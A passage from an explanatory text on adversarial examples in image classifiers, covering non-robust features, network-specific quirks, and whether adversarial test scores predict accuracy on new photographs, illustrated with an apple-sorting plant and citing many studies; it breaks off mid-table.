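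Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that this effect does not require perturbations. A network trained on unaltered images whose labels are all wrong can also do well on the ordinary test set, and Wallace regards the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another model's errors. In reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Discussion and Author Responses* that such errors contain information about features. If a network calls a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green, a second network can learn from that error to associate green with frogs. The two accounts are compatible, since in both, one network passes on patterns that predict real labels.

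Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing non-robust features. They rebuilt each CIFAR-10 training image to keep only what an adversarially trained network responded to, then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. Changing only the data raised accuracy under attack, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, from 4.5% for a network trained on the original images to 48.2%.

### When the mismatch becomes an ordinary failure

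A feature's usefulness is defined as an average over a particular set of images. If the images change, the feature can stop being useful, and the network will then make mistakes even if nobody searches for them.

Suppose the plant's sorter adds the darkness feature to twice the grain feature and labels an apple "sound" if the total is positive. A typical sound apple scores 1 + 2 = 3. A perturbation of 2 steps lowers its score to 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, causing an adversarial failure. If a new orchard's apples have no grain, a sound apple scores 1 and is still labeled correctly, though the sorter has less margin for difficult apples. But if a new washing machine leaves every apple with the grain that used to indicate bruising, sound apples score −1 and the sorter rejects them all. The perturbation test had revealed the sorter's reliance on the grain, but that reliance caused errors at the plant only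 when the washing machine changed the grain.

Medical images provide evidence of this. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelled training on five collections, with random targets and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The new networks' accuracy, averaged over classes so that common ones don't dominate, was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest images, where guessing would score 50%. Since the targets were random, some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described.

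Mouton and colleagues then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely less on non-robust features. They tested both on the usual images and on copies with blur, noise, altered contrast and other corruptions.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, unaltered | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, unaltered | 82.90% | 72.60% |
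| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Non-robust features appear to help while the images stay the same and to do harm when they change. On the pneumonia images, however, adversarial training gave no advantage under corruption. Adversarial training may also help with corruption for other reasons, and Mouton and colleagues did not try training on corrupted images, which could have narrowed the gap. A hospital that always uses the same scanner could reasonably keep the ordinary network, but one about to replace its scanner should test both networks on images from the new scanner.

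### Failures that carry no useful pattern

If two networks learn the same non-robust feature, a perturbation that reverses it should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the original network's perturbations.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that perturbations can also work without any such feature. Nakkiran trained one CIFAR-10 network to attack and ten more of the same design from other random starting points. At each step, the search changed the image *x* to lower

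*L*(attacked network, *x*, target label) + average of *L*(other network, *x*, correct label).

The first term moves the attacked network towards the wrong label, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct label. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the search fooled the attacked network on 98.6% of images. When Nakkiran tested the images on a newly trained network not used in the search, 0.8% produced the target label, compared with 52.1% of images made with ordinary projected gradient descent.

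A network trained on these images with fixed-rule labels then scored only 2.5% on ordinary test images, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on images from ordinary projected gradient descent at the same budget. The first network had learned the visible objects, and gave 75.9% of test images the label that the rule would assign.

In a second example, Nakkiran produced the same kind of weakness by overfitting. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 images, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. A plant whose staff have mislabelled some apples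 should therefore check for overfitting before concluding that a failure reflects a pattern in the apples.

Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they never meant to claim that useful features cause all adversarial examples, only that these features would still leave a classifier vulnerable if every "bug" were fixed. They add that Nakkiran's images strengthen the evidence for a link between transfer and features, because a new network trained on the images that failed to transfer learned nothing useful.

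In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful non-robust features are. They used four methods to train networks on CIFAR-10 images containing only these features. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three learn without labels, by matching altered versions of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to each network's output. With the least successful method, accuracy was only 31% of what the same method achieved on ordinary images, compared with 79% for images containing only robust features.

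Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. This limits the claim by Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't overturn it, because their definition requires only that a feature predict the label, and training without labels may not favor such features. Li and colleagues also found that perturbations rarely transfer between training methods, partly because of how they built the attack. Images perturbed against the label-free matching method left a classifier at 70.3% accuracy, but a simplified version of the same attack reduced it to 33.2%.

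The features can also be useless for the task. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that separate drones from everything else. For one of the three networks, a new network trained on relabelled, strongly perturbed images learned nothing, even about further images perturbed in the same way. But these perturbations changed pixels by at least a quarter of their full range, far beyond the usual limits, so the result may not apply to barely visible changes.

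### How common each kind of failure is

Nakkiran had to deliberately build failures without useful features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often an ordinary search finds such failures. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design, data and settings but different random seeds. (A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters.) They averaged the four networks' confidences to get an ensemble output *F*(*x*) for any image *x*.

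Their measure compares the ensemble's output for an original image *x* and its perturbed copy *x*′:

*JS*Δ = *JS*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*x*′)) ÷ average *JS*(*F*(*a*), *F*(*b*)).

Here *JS* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. *a* is an ordinary image from the original class, and *b* is an ordinary image from the class that the attacked network now predicts. A value of 1 means the perturbation changed the ensemble's output as much as, for example, replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would. A value near 0 means the ensemble's output hardly changed, so the failure is a quirk of the attacked network. Crawford and colleagues call such a failure an "adversarial bug".

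They attacked a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and a smaller ResNet18 trained on the SVHN house numbers, using 100 steps of projected gradient descent towards a chosen wrong label. The table gives the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10. A dash means they report no figure for that budget.

| ℓ∞ budget | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | SVHN, ordinary training | SVHN, adversarial training |
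|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – | 34.7% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 21.5% | 14.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% | – | 1.3% |

The remaining attacks changed the ensemble's output more, which Crawford and colleagues attribute mainly to non-robust features. They describe the two kinds of failure as ends of a spectrum, so the share of attacks assigned to each kind depends on the cut-off. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 1/255, 51.4% of successful attacks fall below 0.05 and 23.1% below 0.01.

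For that network, quirks cause most of the failures found at the smallest budget and almost none at the usual 8/255. A photograph that fails because of a quirk at 3/255 still has that misclassified neighbour at 8/255, but the search can now go further and reverse a learned pattern instead. Crawford and colleagues suggest that gradients lead the search to such patterns because the patterns shaped the loss throughout training. The diagnosis therefore applies to a particular perturbed image and the search that found it, since the same photograph can yield both kinds of failure.

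A value above 0.10 also doesn't guarantee that the other networks make the same mistake. At 8/255, nearly all the attacks on Crawford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network exceeded 0.10, while only about half of Nakkiran's ordinary perturbations produced the target label on a new network. The two studies used different networks and numbers of search steps. They also used different standards, because an ensemble can lose some confidence in "cat" and still label the image "cat". A tester should record the copies' labels as well as their confidences.

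Crawford and colleagues also tried a test that takes less compute because it needs no extra networks once the failing images exist. They augmented the images with the mild random changes used in training: horizontal flips, crops, rotations of up to 2 degrees and shifts in colour. About 95% of the standard adversarial images kept the wrong target label. Nakkiran's method builds images that are meant not to transfer, and about 86% of these reverted to the correct label, while only 4% kept the wrong one. A network trained with augmentation should learn patterns that survive it, whereas a quirk may depend on the exact position of each pixel.

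The striking contrast comes from a test of the two extremes. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one, and one set of images was built specifically not to transfer. Quirks that an ordinary search finds at a budget of 1/255 may revert less reliably.

The two kinds of failure also respond to different remedies. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's parameters shift slightly. The method protected against quirks. At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, it cut the share of attacks below 0.01 from 23.1% to 0.5% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it didn't make the learned, non-robust features harder to reverse. The average change needed to manipulate them stayed at about 3 brightness steps, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network.

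### Replaying failures on retrained copies

A tester can combine the two checks. Four copies follows Crawford and colleagues, and the other numbers are suggestions.

1. Train four copies of the classifier on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed.
2. Take 200 or more test images that the original and all four copies classify correctly. Retrained networks disagree about some ordinary images too, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports, and this step excludes those disagreements.
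3. Search for failures on the original classifier at several budgets, including small ones. Save each failing image and its wrong label.
4. Replay the saved images on the copies. For each copy, record whether it gives the correct label, the same wrong label or a different wrong label.
5. As a control, replay each photograph with its perturbation turned upside down, as in the experiments on people. If the copies fail as often, they are sensitive to any change of that size.
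6. Make 20 mildly augmented versions of each failing image, using changes from the training recipe, and show them to the original classifier. Do the same with the unaltered photographs, to check that augmentation alone causes few errors.

| Retrained copies | After augmentation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same wrong label | Wrong label stays | A pattern learned from the data |
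| Mostly correct | Correct label returns | A quirk of one network's parameters |
| Mostly different wrong labels | Either | A shared pattern that the copies use differently, or general fragility |
| Mostly correct | Wrong label stays | Undecided: the original may have learned a pattern that the copies missed |

Two networks give the same perturbed image different wrong labels often enough to justify a separate row. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested perturbed images on other networks and found that most of the mistakes matched the original network's. But on STL-10, a ten-class photograph dataset, the second network gave a different wrong label to about 20% of images from a single-step targeted attack, even when both networks had the same design and starting parameters. The researchers' explanation is that a perturbed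 cat image can contain patterns of both dogs and frogs, which the two networks weigh differently.

The procedure is more reliable for a batch of failures than for one image. If all four copies classify an image correctly, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 53% of all possible copies would misclassify it. Crawford and colleagues add that their measure may not work when accuracy varies a lot from one training run to the next.

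A shared failure doesn't prove that the data are at fault, because the copies also share a design, a training method and any wrong labels. Training another network with a different design helps to separate these causes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that perturbations transfer more strongly among adversarially trained networks than among ordinary ones, even across designs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that perturbations computed on a robust network transfer better to ordinary ones. A tester should therefore compare transfer rates only between classifiers trained in the same way.

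A perturbation that doesn't transfer may still exploit a learned pattern rather than a quirk. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes two simple models trained on the same specially altered digits. They were vulnerable to different small perturbations because they had learned different patterns from the same images. Copies of a model that differ only in their seed are less likely to learn different patterns, which is another reason to start with them.

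A retrained network will probably have quirks of its own. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that, across MNIST networks trained from five seeds, the size of adversarial perturbations varied less between seeds for the same image than between images for the same seed. So an image that was easy to perturb against the old network is likely to be easy to perturb against the new one, even if the old perturbation no longer works. The plant should run a new search for adversarial perturbations on any replacement before concluding that it is more robust.

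If most failures are quirks, the plant has little reason to expect them on real apples, and it could average the predictions of several copies of the network so that one copy's quirk usually doesn't change the result. If most failures reflect a learned pattern, the plant should look for ordinary changes that could disturb that pattern, such as new image compression, a different lens or another way of washing the fruit, and photograph apples under those conditions.

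For the website, the distinction matters most when uploaders cannot see the filter's parameters. If an uploader trains a similar network and perturbs pictures against it, the ones that also fool the filter will mostly exploit failures the two networks share. Saved pictures that exploit one filter's quirks stop working when the site retrains it, but at Nakkiran's rate, about half of the ordinary perturbations would still produce their intended label on the new network. The site can measure its own rate by keeping the failing pictures from each test and running them through the next version of the filter before release.

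## Check whether adversarial test scores predict accuracy on new photographs

Suppose a supplier offers the packing plant two sorters, and sorter A withstands projected gradient descent on more images than sorter B. The plant's owner wants to know whether A will also make fewer mistakes on unperturbed photographs of next season's apples. It might, because it probably relies less on faint patterns such as the grain of the skin, which a new washing machine could alter. But adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, so A might do worse. The most direct way to find out is to test many classifiers on both perturbed images and new photographs and see whether the two scores are correlated.

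### Effective and relative robustness

The comparison needs two sets of unaltered photographs, one from the same source as the training images and one from a different source. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it is later used on, and it usually lowers accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes two classifiers that are hard to rank. One scores 80% on the usual photographs and 75% on the new ones, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The first loses far less accuracy, but the second is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs.

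They therefore use two measures. Let acc₁(*f*) be the accuracy of classifier *f* on the usual photographs and acc₂(*f*) its accuracy on the new ones. Let β(*a*) be the accuracy on the new photographs that ordinarily trained classifiers typically reach if they score *a* on the usual ones. Then

effective robustness: ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*));

relative robustness: τ(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*),

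where *f*′ is the version of *f* trained with some method meant to make it more robust. To find β, Taori and colleagues plot the two accuracies of many ordinary classifiers and fit a straight line. They first convert each accuracy *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a line through the raw percentages could run past 100%.

Suppose ordinary classifiers that score 80% on the usual photographs typically score 66% on the new ones, and those that score 90% typically score 80%. The first classifier then has an effective robustness of 75 − 66 = +9 points, and the second has 76 − 80 = −4. If the first is an adversarially trained version of the second, its relative robustness is 75 − 76 = −1. Adversarial training has made it much better on the new photographs than other classifiers of the same ordinary accuracy, but the plant would still misjudge one more apple in every hundred with it than with the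 second classifier.

The baseline matters because ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on new photographs so well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared 219 ImageNet classifiers on the original test set and on ImageNetV2, a new set collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. After a similar conversion, ordinary accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the new set. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and several other collections, longer training, more images or a different design changed both accuracies but rarely the relationship between them. Any property that correlates with ordinary accuracy will therefore seem to predict accuracy on new photographs, even if it contributes nothing itself.

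The line does not always fit. Miller and colleagues tested classifiers on tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training images. Classifiers with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on the new slides. A tester should check how well the line fits before drawing strong conclusions from a classifier's distance from it.

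### Tests on 204 ImageNet classifiers

Taori and colleagues tested 204 existing ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. These classifiers included 78 with ordinary training, 86 intended to be robust, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet's standard training set. Some conditions altered existing images with noise, blur, simulated weather or projected gradient descent attacks. The attacks had small budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.1 and 0.5 under ℓ2. Seven test sets contained only unmodified images.

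Among classifiers not trained in the ordinary way, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks and 0.24 with robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Based on the squared correlations, attack scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in effective robustness, and corruption scores for about 6%.

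The correlations may be weak partly because there was little effective robustness to predict. ImageNetV2 differs only subtly from ImageNet, and among the more accurate classifiers even the best had an effective robustness of about 2 points. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other unmodified test sets, where no single synthetic test was a consistent predictor. Brightness and blur tests predicted results on newly collected photographs better than most. However, classifiers trained on brightness changes or blur gained no substantial effective robustness on those photographs, so the correlation does not imply causation.

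Training on more data helped more reliably, though not by much. One classifier trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5, but another trained on 300 million images had −0.23. Removing images or whole classes from the standard training set lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Taori and colleagues suggest that the variety or quality of the data may matter more than the quantity.

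### Neighbouring video frames

Adversarial training did help with small changes between the frames of a video. The researchers take one frame from each clip as an anchor and collect up to 20 neighbouring frames that look similar to people. The classifier's accuracy on the anchors is acc₁, and acc₂ is the share of clips for which it labels all the selected frames correctly. Like adversarial robustness, acc₂ measures the worst case over a set of similar images, but a camera recorded all of them.

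Adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection of clips and 4.9 on another. This means they lost less accuracy between the anchor frame and the worst frame than ordinary classifiers with the same anchor accuracy would have. Attack scores predicted effective robustness better on these clips than on any other set of unmodified images. So resistance to tiny computed changes carries over, to some extent, to tiny natural ones.

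However, the adversarially trained classifiers had started from a lower accuracy, and their smaller loss did not make up for it. For ResNet-50, a common design, their average relative robustness was −8.5 points on the first collection, meaning that an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled every frame correctly in about eight or nine more clips per hundred than the adversarially trained versions did. On the second collection it was −0.7 points, or about 18 of 2,530 clips, which could be chance. If the plant photographs each apple several times as it rolls past, an adversarially trained sorter may change its answer less often between frames and still be wrong about more apples.

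### Results in favour of adversarial training

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the public ranking, reports what looks like the opposite result. Ranked CIFAR-10 classifiers with higher accuracy under attack also tended to be more accurate on all three of the other image sets tested: CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of the original data collection; CINIC-10, whose images come from ImageNet; and a set of corrupted images.

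Croce and colleagues note that accuracy under attack often rose with ordinary accuracy, but they did not adjust for this. Since ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10 almost perfectly, it could explain the correlation on those two collections. They say their conclusions agree qualitatively with those of Taori and colleagues.

A stronger exception is ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. One adversarially trained classifier had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on these pictures and a relative robustness of +5.7, meaning it was more accurate on them than its ordinary counterpart. A likely reason is that a painted or carved dog lacks the fine texture of fur. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders, 2020) cites earlier evidence that adversarial training makes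 networks rely less on texture.

Adversarial images can also be used for training. A classifier trained with AdvProp, which adds them to the ordinary images to improve recognition, reached 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, the highest among the classifiers trained without extra data that Taori and colleagues examined. Its effective robustness was 7.5 points.

Adversarial training can also help when developers reuse a network for a new task. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) cites a finding by Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) that adversarially trained ImageNet networks can be a better starting point than ordinary ones, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet itself. This matters to a plant that adapts an existing network to sort apples. But the plant will train the network further on its own photographs,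 whereas a test for distribution shift measures how well a finished sorter handles photographs unlike those it was trained on.

### Reliance on backgrounds

A background can predict the label in the training photographs even if it has nothing to do with the object. If most of the plant's bruised apples came from an orchard that used green trays, a sorter could learn to label apples as bruised when it sees a green tray. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious feature, and they call a pattern that belongs to the object itself a core feature. Moayeri and colleagues argue that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on spurious features.

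Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 1 to the darkness of the apple and 0 to everything else. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift its score by up to ε. Now suppose that three features of the tray carry the same signal in the training photographs, and the classifier gives each of the four features a weight of ¼. Its scores on those photographs stay the same, but the attacker must divide the budget among four features and can shift the score by only ε/2. The classifier is now harder to attack, but a new tray is more likely to cause errors because three of the four features it uses belong to the tray.

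With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so the shift is ε in both cases. The background then offers protection only if its features vary on a larger scale than the object's, because features that vary more need less weight. The theory therefore predicts a stronger effect from ℓ2 training than from ℓ∞ training.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two designs, two distances (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) and five perturbation budgets for each. In one test, software cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds, either from the same class or chosen at random. When the backgrounds changed from same-class to random, nine of the ten ℓ2 networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks did, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. For one ℓ2 network with a large budget, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its initial value, compared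 with 9.7% for the ordinary network of the same design.

The same pattern appeared with water birds and land birds when 95% of the training pictures showed the bird against its usual background. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy on unusual backgrounds than ordinary networks did. The losses generally grew with the budget.

Moayeri and colleagues also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, while the ratio of accuracy on corrupted images to ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that adversarial training reduces robustness specifically when backgrounds no longer match the labels.

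The ObjectNet result is weaker evidence than the result with pasted backgrounds, because viewpoint and rotation changed too, and the ratio of new to ordinary accuracy does not fully control for the latter. Suppose a shift lowers every ordinary classifier's accuracy by 2 units on the converted scale that Taori and colleagues use. A classifier with 80% accuracy would fall to 35%, and one with 60% would fall to 17%. Their ratios would be 0.44 and 0.28, although both classifiers lie on the baseline and so have an effective robustness of zero.

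In another experiment, they tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red for five classes and slightly green for the other five, with some exceptions, and trained ordinary networks on them. The more consistently the tint matched the class, the better the networks resisted attacks on test images with the same tints. So sorter A might have a higher adversarial score because it has learned to recognise the trays.

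### The cost on ordinary photographs

If adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, it is likely to lower accuracy on new photographs too, because many of them will closely resemble the old ones. Gulshad and colleagues measured this loss on five image collections. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted each kind of perturbation until it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points, then trained networks on the perturbed images. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images in four of the five collections. Training on elastic distortions, wavy distortions or partly covered images did not reduce it, and also improved resistance to adversarial perturbations.

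Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine ImageNet in more detail in *Natural Jammers*. They ran pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the 50,000 unmodified validation images and recorded which mistakes each network made. The table gives the results as percentages of all the images.

| Design and ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary network's accuracy | Mistakes corrected by robust network | New mistakes by robust network | Robust network's accuracy |
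|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1/255 | 76.2% | 4.5% | 8.6% | 72.0% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 76.2% | 3.6% | 15.9% | 63.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2, 4/255 | 78.5% | 4.0% | 14.1% | 68.4% |
| ViT-B/16, 1/255 | 81.1% | 3.1% | 10.9% | 73.3% |
| ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 75.9% | 3.7% | 13.0% | 66.5% |

Across all 17 comparisons, the robust networks corrected mistakes on 3% to 5% of the images and made new ones on 8% to 21%. Raising the perturbation budget ε greatly increased the new mistakes and slightly reduced the corrections. The accuracy lost through adversarial training therefore depends on ε, and for ResNet-50 it ranged from 4 points to 12.

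Zhang and colleagues attribute the robust ResNet-50's corrections of the ordinary network's mistakes to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary network on unmodified photographs. When they removed fine detail from the images that only the robust network had classified correctly, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. This is suggestive, but they selected these images because the ordinary network was wrong, so any change could only improve its score on them. Removing fine detail also spoiled about 15% of the images that both networks had classified correctly. Two ordinary networks with different random seeds would also correct some of each other's mistakes, so some of the corrections may have nothing to do with robustness.

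Adversarial training can also make a classifier's confidence less informative. Croce and colleagues found that the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 21 percentage points for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and 4 points for an ordinary one, mostly because the robust classifiers' confidence was too low. If the plant sends apples classified with low confidence to an inspector, a robust sorter could send far too many. Rescaling the confidences corrects much of this gap.

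### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the effect depends on the kind of shift. Adversarial training made classifiers steadier across nearly identical video frames and helped with images that lack the usual texture. It had no consistent effect on newly collected photographs of the same kind, and it tended to hurt when backgrounds no longer matched the labels. A single correlation across many shifts averages these effects.

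The choice of classifiers to compare matters as much. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network was less accurate on unaltered images than their ordinary one. The most robust network in Bunzel's later comparison beat Mądry's robust network both on unaltered images and under attack, but was still slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered images. A buyer who used adversarial scores to choose between the two robust networks would get the one with higher ordinary accuracy, which will probably do better on new photographs too. But using those scores to choose between the ordinary network and either robust one would lead the buyer to the less accurate network. A ranking of robust classifiers can therefore show a positive correlation between adversarial score and accuracy that would mislead somebody deciding whether to use adversarial training at all.

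Extra training data can also make adversarial robustness appear to improve accuracy on new photographs. Croce and colleagues note that extra data reduces the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy. In the version of the ranking they show, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier had used extra images and scored 92.2% on unaltered photographs, while the most robust one trained without them scored 88.5%. If A's supplier used adversarial training and ten times as many apples, A's better results next season may be due to the extra apples rather than the adversarial training.

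In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026), Wang, Pan and Wang work out when perturbations should help or hurt. Their data contain a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious one that matches it for a chosen share of examples. They train a linear classifier, perturb every training example against it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed examples. They then test both on data in which the spurious feature carries no information.

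The effect of training on perturbed data depends on how strongly the spurious feature predicts the label and on which feature separates the classes more clearly. When the spurious feature is a strong predictor and separates the classes more clearly than the core feature, this training lowers accuracy after the shift under either distance. But ℓ∞ perturbations can raise accuracy when the spurious feature is only a moderate predictor, or when it is a strong predictor but the core feature is clearer. Wang and colleagues obtained matching results when they perturbed the data at every training step, as in standard adversarial training.

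This fits the weaker and less consistent background effects that Moayeri and colleagues found for ℓ∞ networks. But the theory covers only linear classifiers, and Wang and colleagues tested it only on artificial data with two features. They acknowledge that it is hard to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes in real photographs. The plant could estimate how often green trays accompany bruised apples but would struggle to measure this separation.

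### Large pretrained models

Many developers now take a network already trained on millions of images and train it further on their own task. Li and colleagues compared seven methods of further training across 231 models, none of them adversarially trained. Retraining every parameter gave the highest average accuracy on unfamiliar styles of picture (73%), and retraining only the final layer gave the lowest (61%). However, on a combined measure of ordinary accuracy and adversarial robustness, retraining every parameter scored about 20% below the average of the seven methods on CIFAR-100 and on a collection of bird species. The contrast is only approximate because the two measurements used different image collections, but a developer who chose a method by the combined measure would have rejected the one that was most accurate on new styles.

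The choice of pretrained network also matters. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, is unusually robust to natural distribution shifts. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites evidence that the main reason is the diversity of its training images. CLIP can still fail on specialised tasks. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. In that study, CLIP and similar models did well on simple images but much worse on complex real ones, including tissue slides and wildlife photographs.

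In that study, methods that improved accuracy under one shift tended to improve it under others. This doesn't contradict Taori and colleagues, because the shifts involved unfamiliar conditions, rare groups and spurious features, not adversarial attacks, and because a generally more accurate model would produce the same pattern. Two of the 26 methods do add adversarial noise to the training images, but simple random changes to those images gave the best results overall.

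*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), the largest recent comparison of adversarial training for pretrained networks, tested them only on computed attacks and artificial corruptions, not on new photographs. It covers 40 networks, with 5 to 90 million parameters each, and 7,200 measurements on six collections. Convolutional networks, an older type, often did best after adversarial training if they had first learned from large labelled collections. The paper cites later evidence that synthetic tests predict natural robustness better when they cover a broad range of changes, but it acknowledges that a gap remains. Its rankings should therefore be more useful to a website operator concerned about attacks than to a plant operator concerned about photographs from a new orchard.

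When the developer knows how conditions will change, training on those changes can work better than adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes using generative models to learn how natural conditions alter images and training classifiers on the altered versions. In difficult natural conditions, these classifiers were up to 20 to 30 percentage points more accurate than leading adversarially robust ones. These gains depend on having examples of the conditions to learn from.

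### Comparing the two sorters

The plant should not choose A on its adversarial score alone. If only one of the two sorters is adversarially trained, the score is a poor predictor of accuracy next season, and the sorter with the higher score may be the less accurate one. The plant can instead photograph apples from an orchard that supplied neither sorter's training images, have an inspector label them, and run both sorters on every photograph.

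The useful counts are the apples that only A gets right and those that only B gets right. Suppose the sorters differ as much as the two networks in the first row of the table. On 1,000 photographs, only A would be right on about 45 and only B on about 86. That difference of 41 is well above the roughly 22 that chance would usually produce at most. On 200 photographs, the counts would be about 9 and 17, and the difference of 8 could easily be due to chance.

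The plant must not build the test from photographs that B is known to get wrong, because B would score zero and almost any other sorter would look better. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only images that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate classifiers, each extra point of ordinary accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

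To find out why one sorter does better on the new photographs, the plant would also need a baseline. It could train perhaps ten ordinary sorters on different amounts of data, plot their accuracy on the new photographs against their accuracy on the old ones, and fit a line. If A lies above the line, it is more accurate on the new photographs than its accuracy on the old ones would predict. If it still gets fewer new apples right than B, its method has some value but lowers accuracy too much. The supplier might then try a smaller ε or more training photographs.

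The website needs the adversarial score even if it doesn't predict accuracy on new photographs, because some uploaders will attack the filter. It should still measure how much accuracy a robust filter loses on innocent pictures, using recent uploads instead of the supplier's test set. How common attacks must be before a robust filter is worth using depends on that loss, which may be larger on pictures unlike those the filter learned from.

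## Choose tests for a classifier that faces no attacker

Nobody at the packing plant gains from a wrong label, so the sorter's tests serve two purposes. One is to estimate how often the sorter will misjudge the apples that pass under its camera, which requires images drawn at random from ordinary use. The other is to find which apples or conditions it handles badly, so the plant can address them. This goes faster if the tester searches for cases the sorter is likely to get wrong.

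### Four sources of test images

The plant can photograph more apples, corrupt its existing photographs at random, change them in specified ways, or use a generative model to make new ones.

| Source | Realism | Certainty of the label | Cost | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh photographs | Complete, for the conditions on the day | High: an inspector can cut the apple open | An inspector's time for every apple | Any that are common enough to turn up |
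| Random corruptions, such as noise and blur | Depends on how well software imitates the camera | High if mild, but heavy blur can hide a bruise | Almost nothing per image | Sensitivity to the corruptions on the list |
| Specified changes, such as rotation | Fair | High within sensible limits | Almost nothing per image | Sensitivity to the changes on the list |
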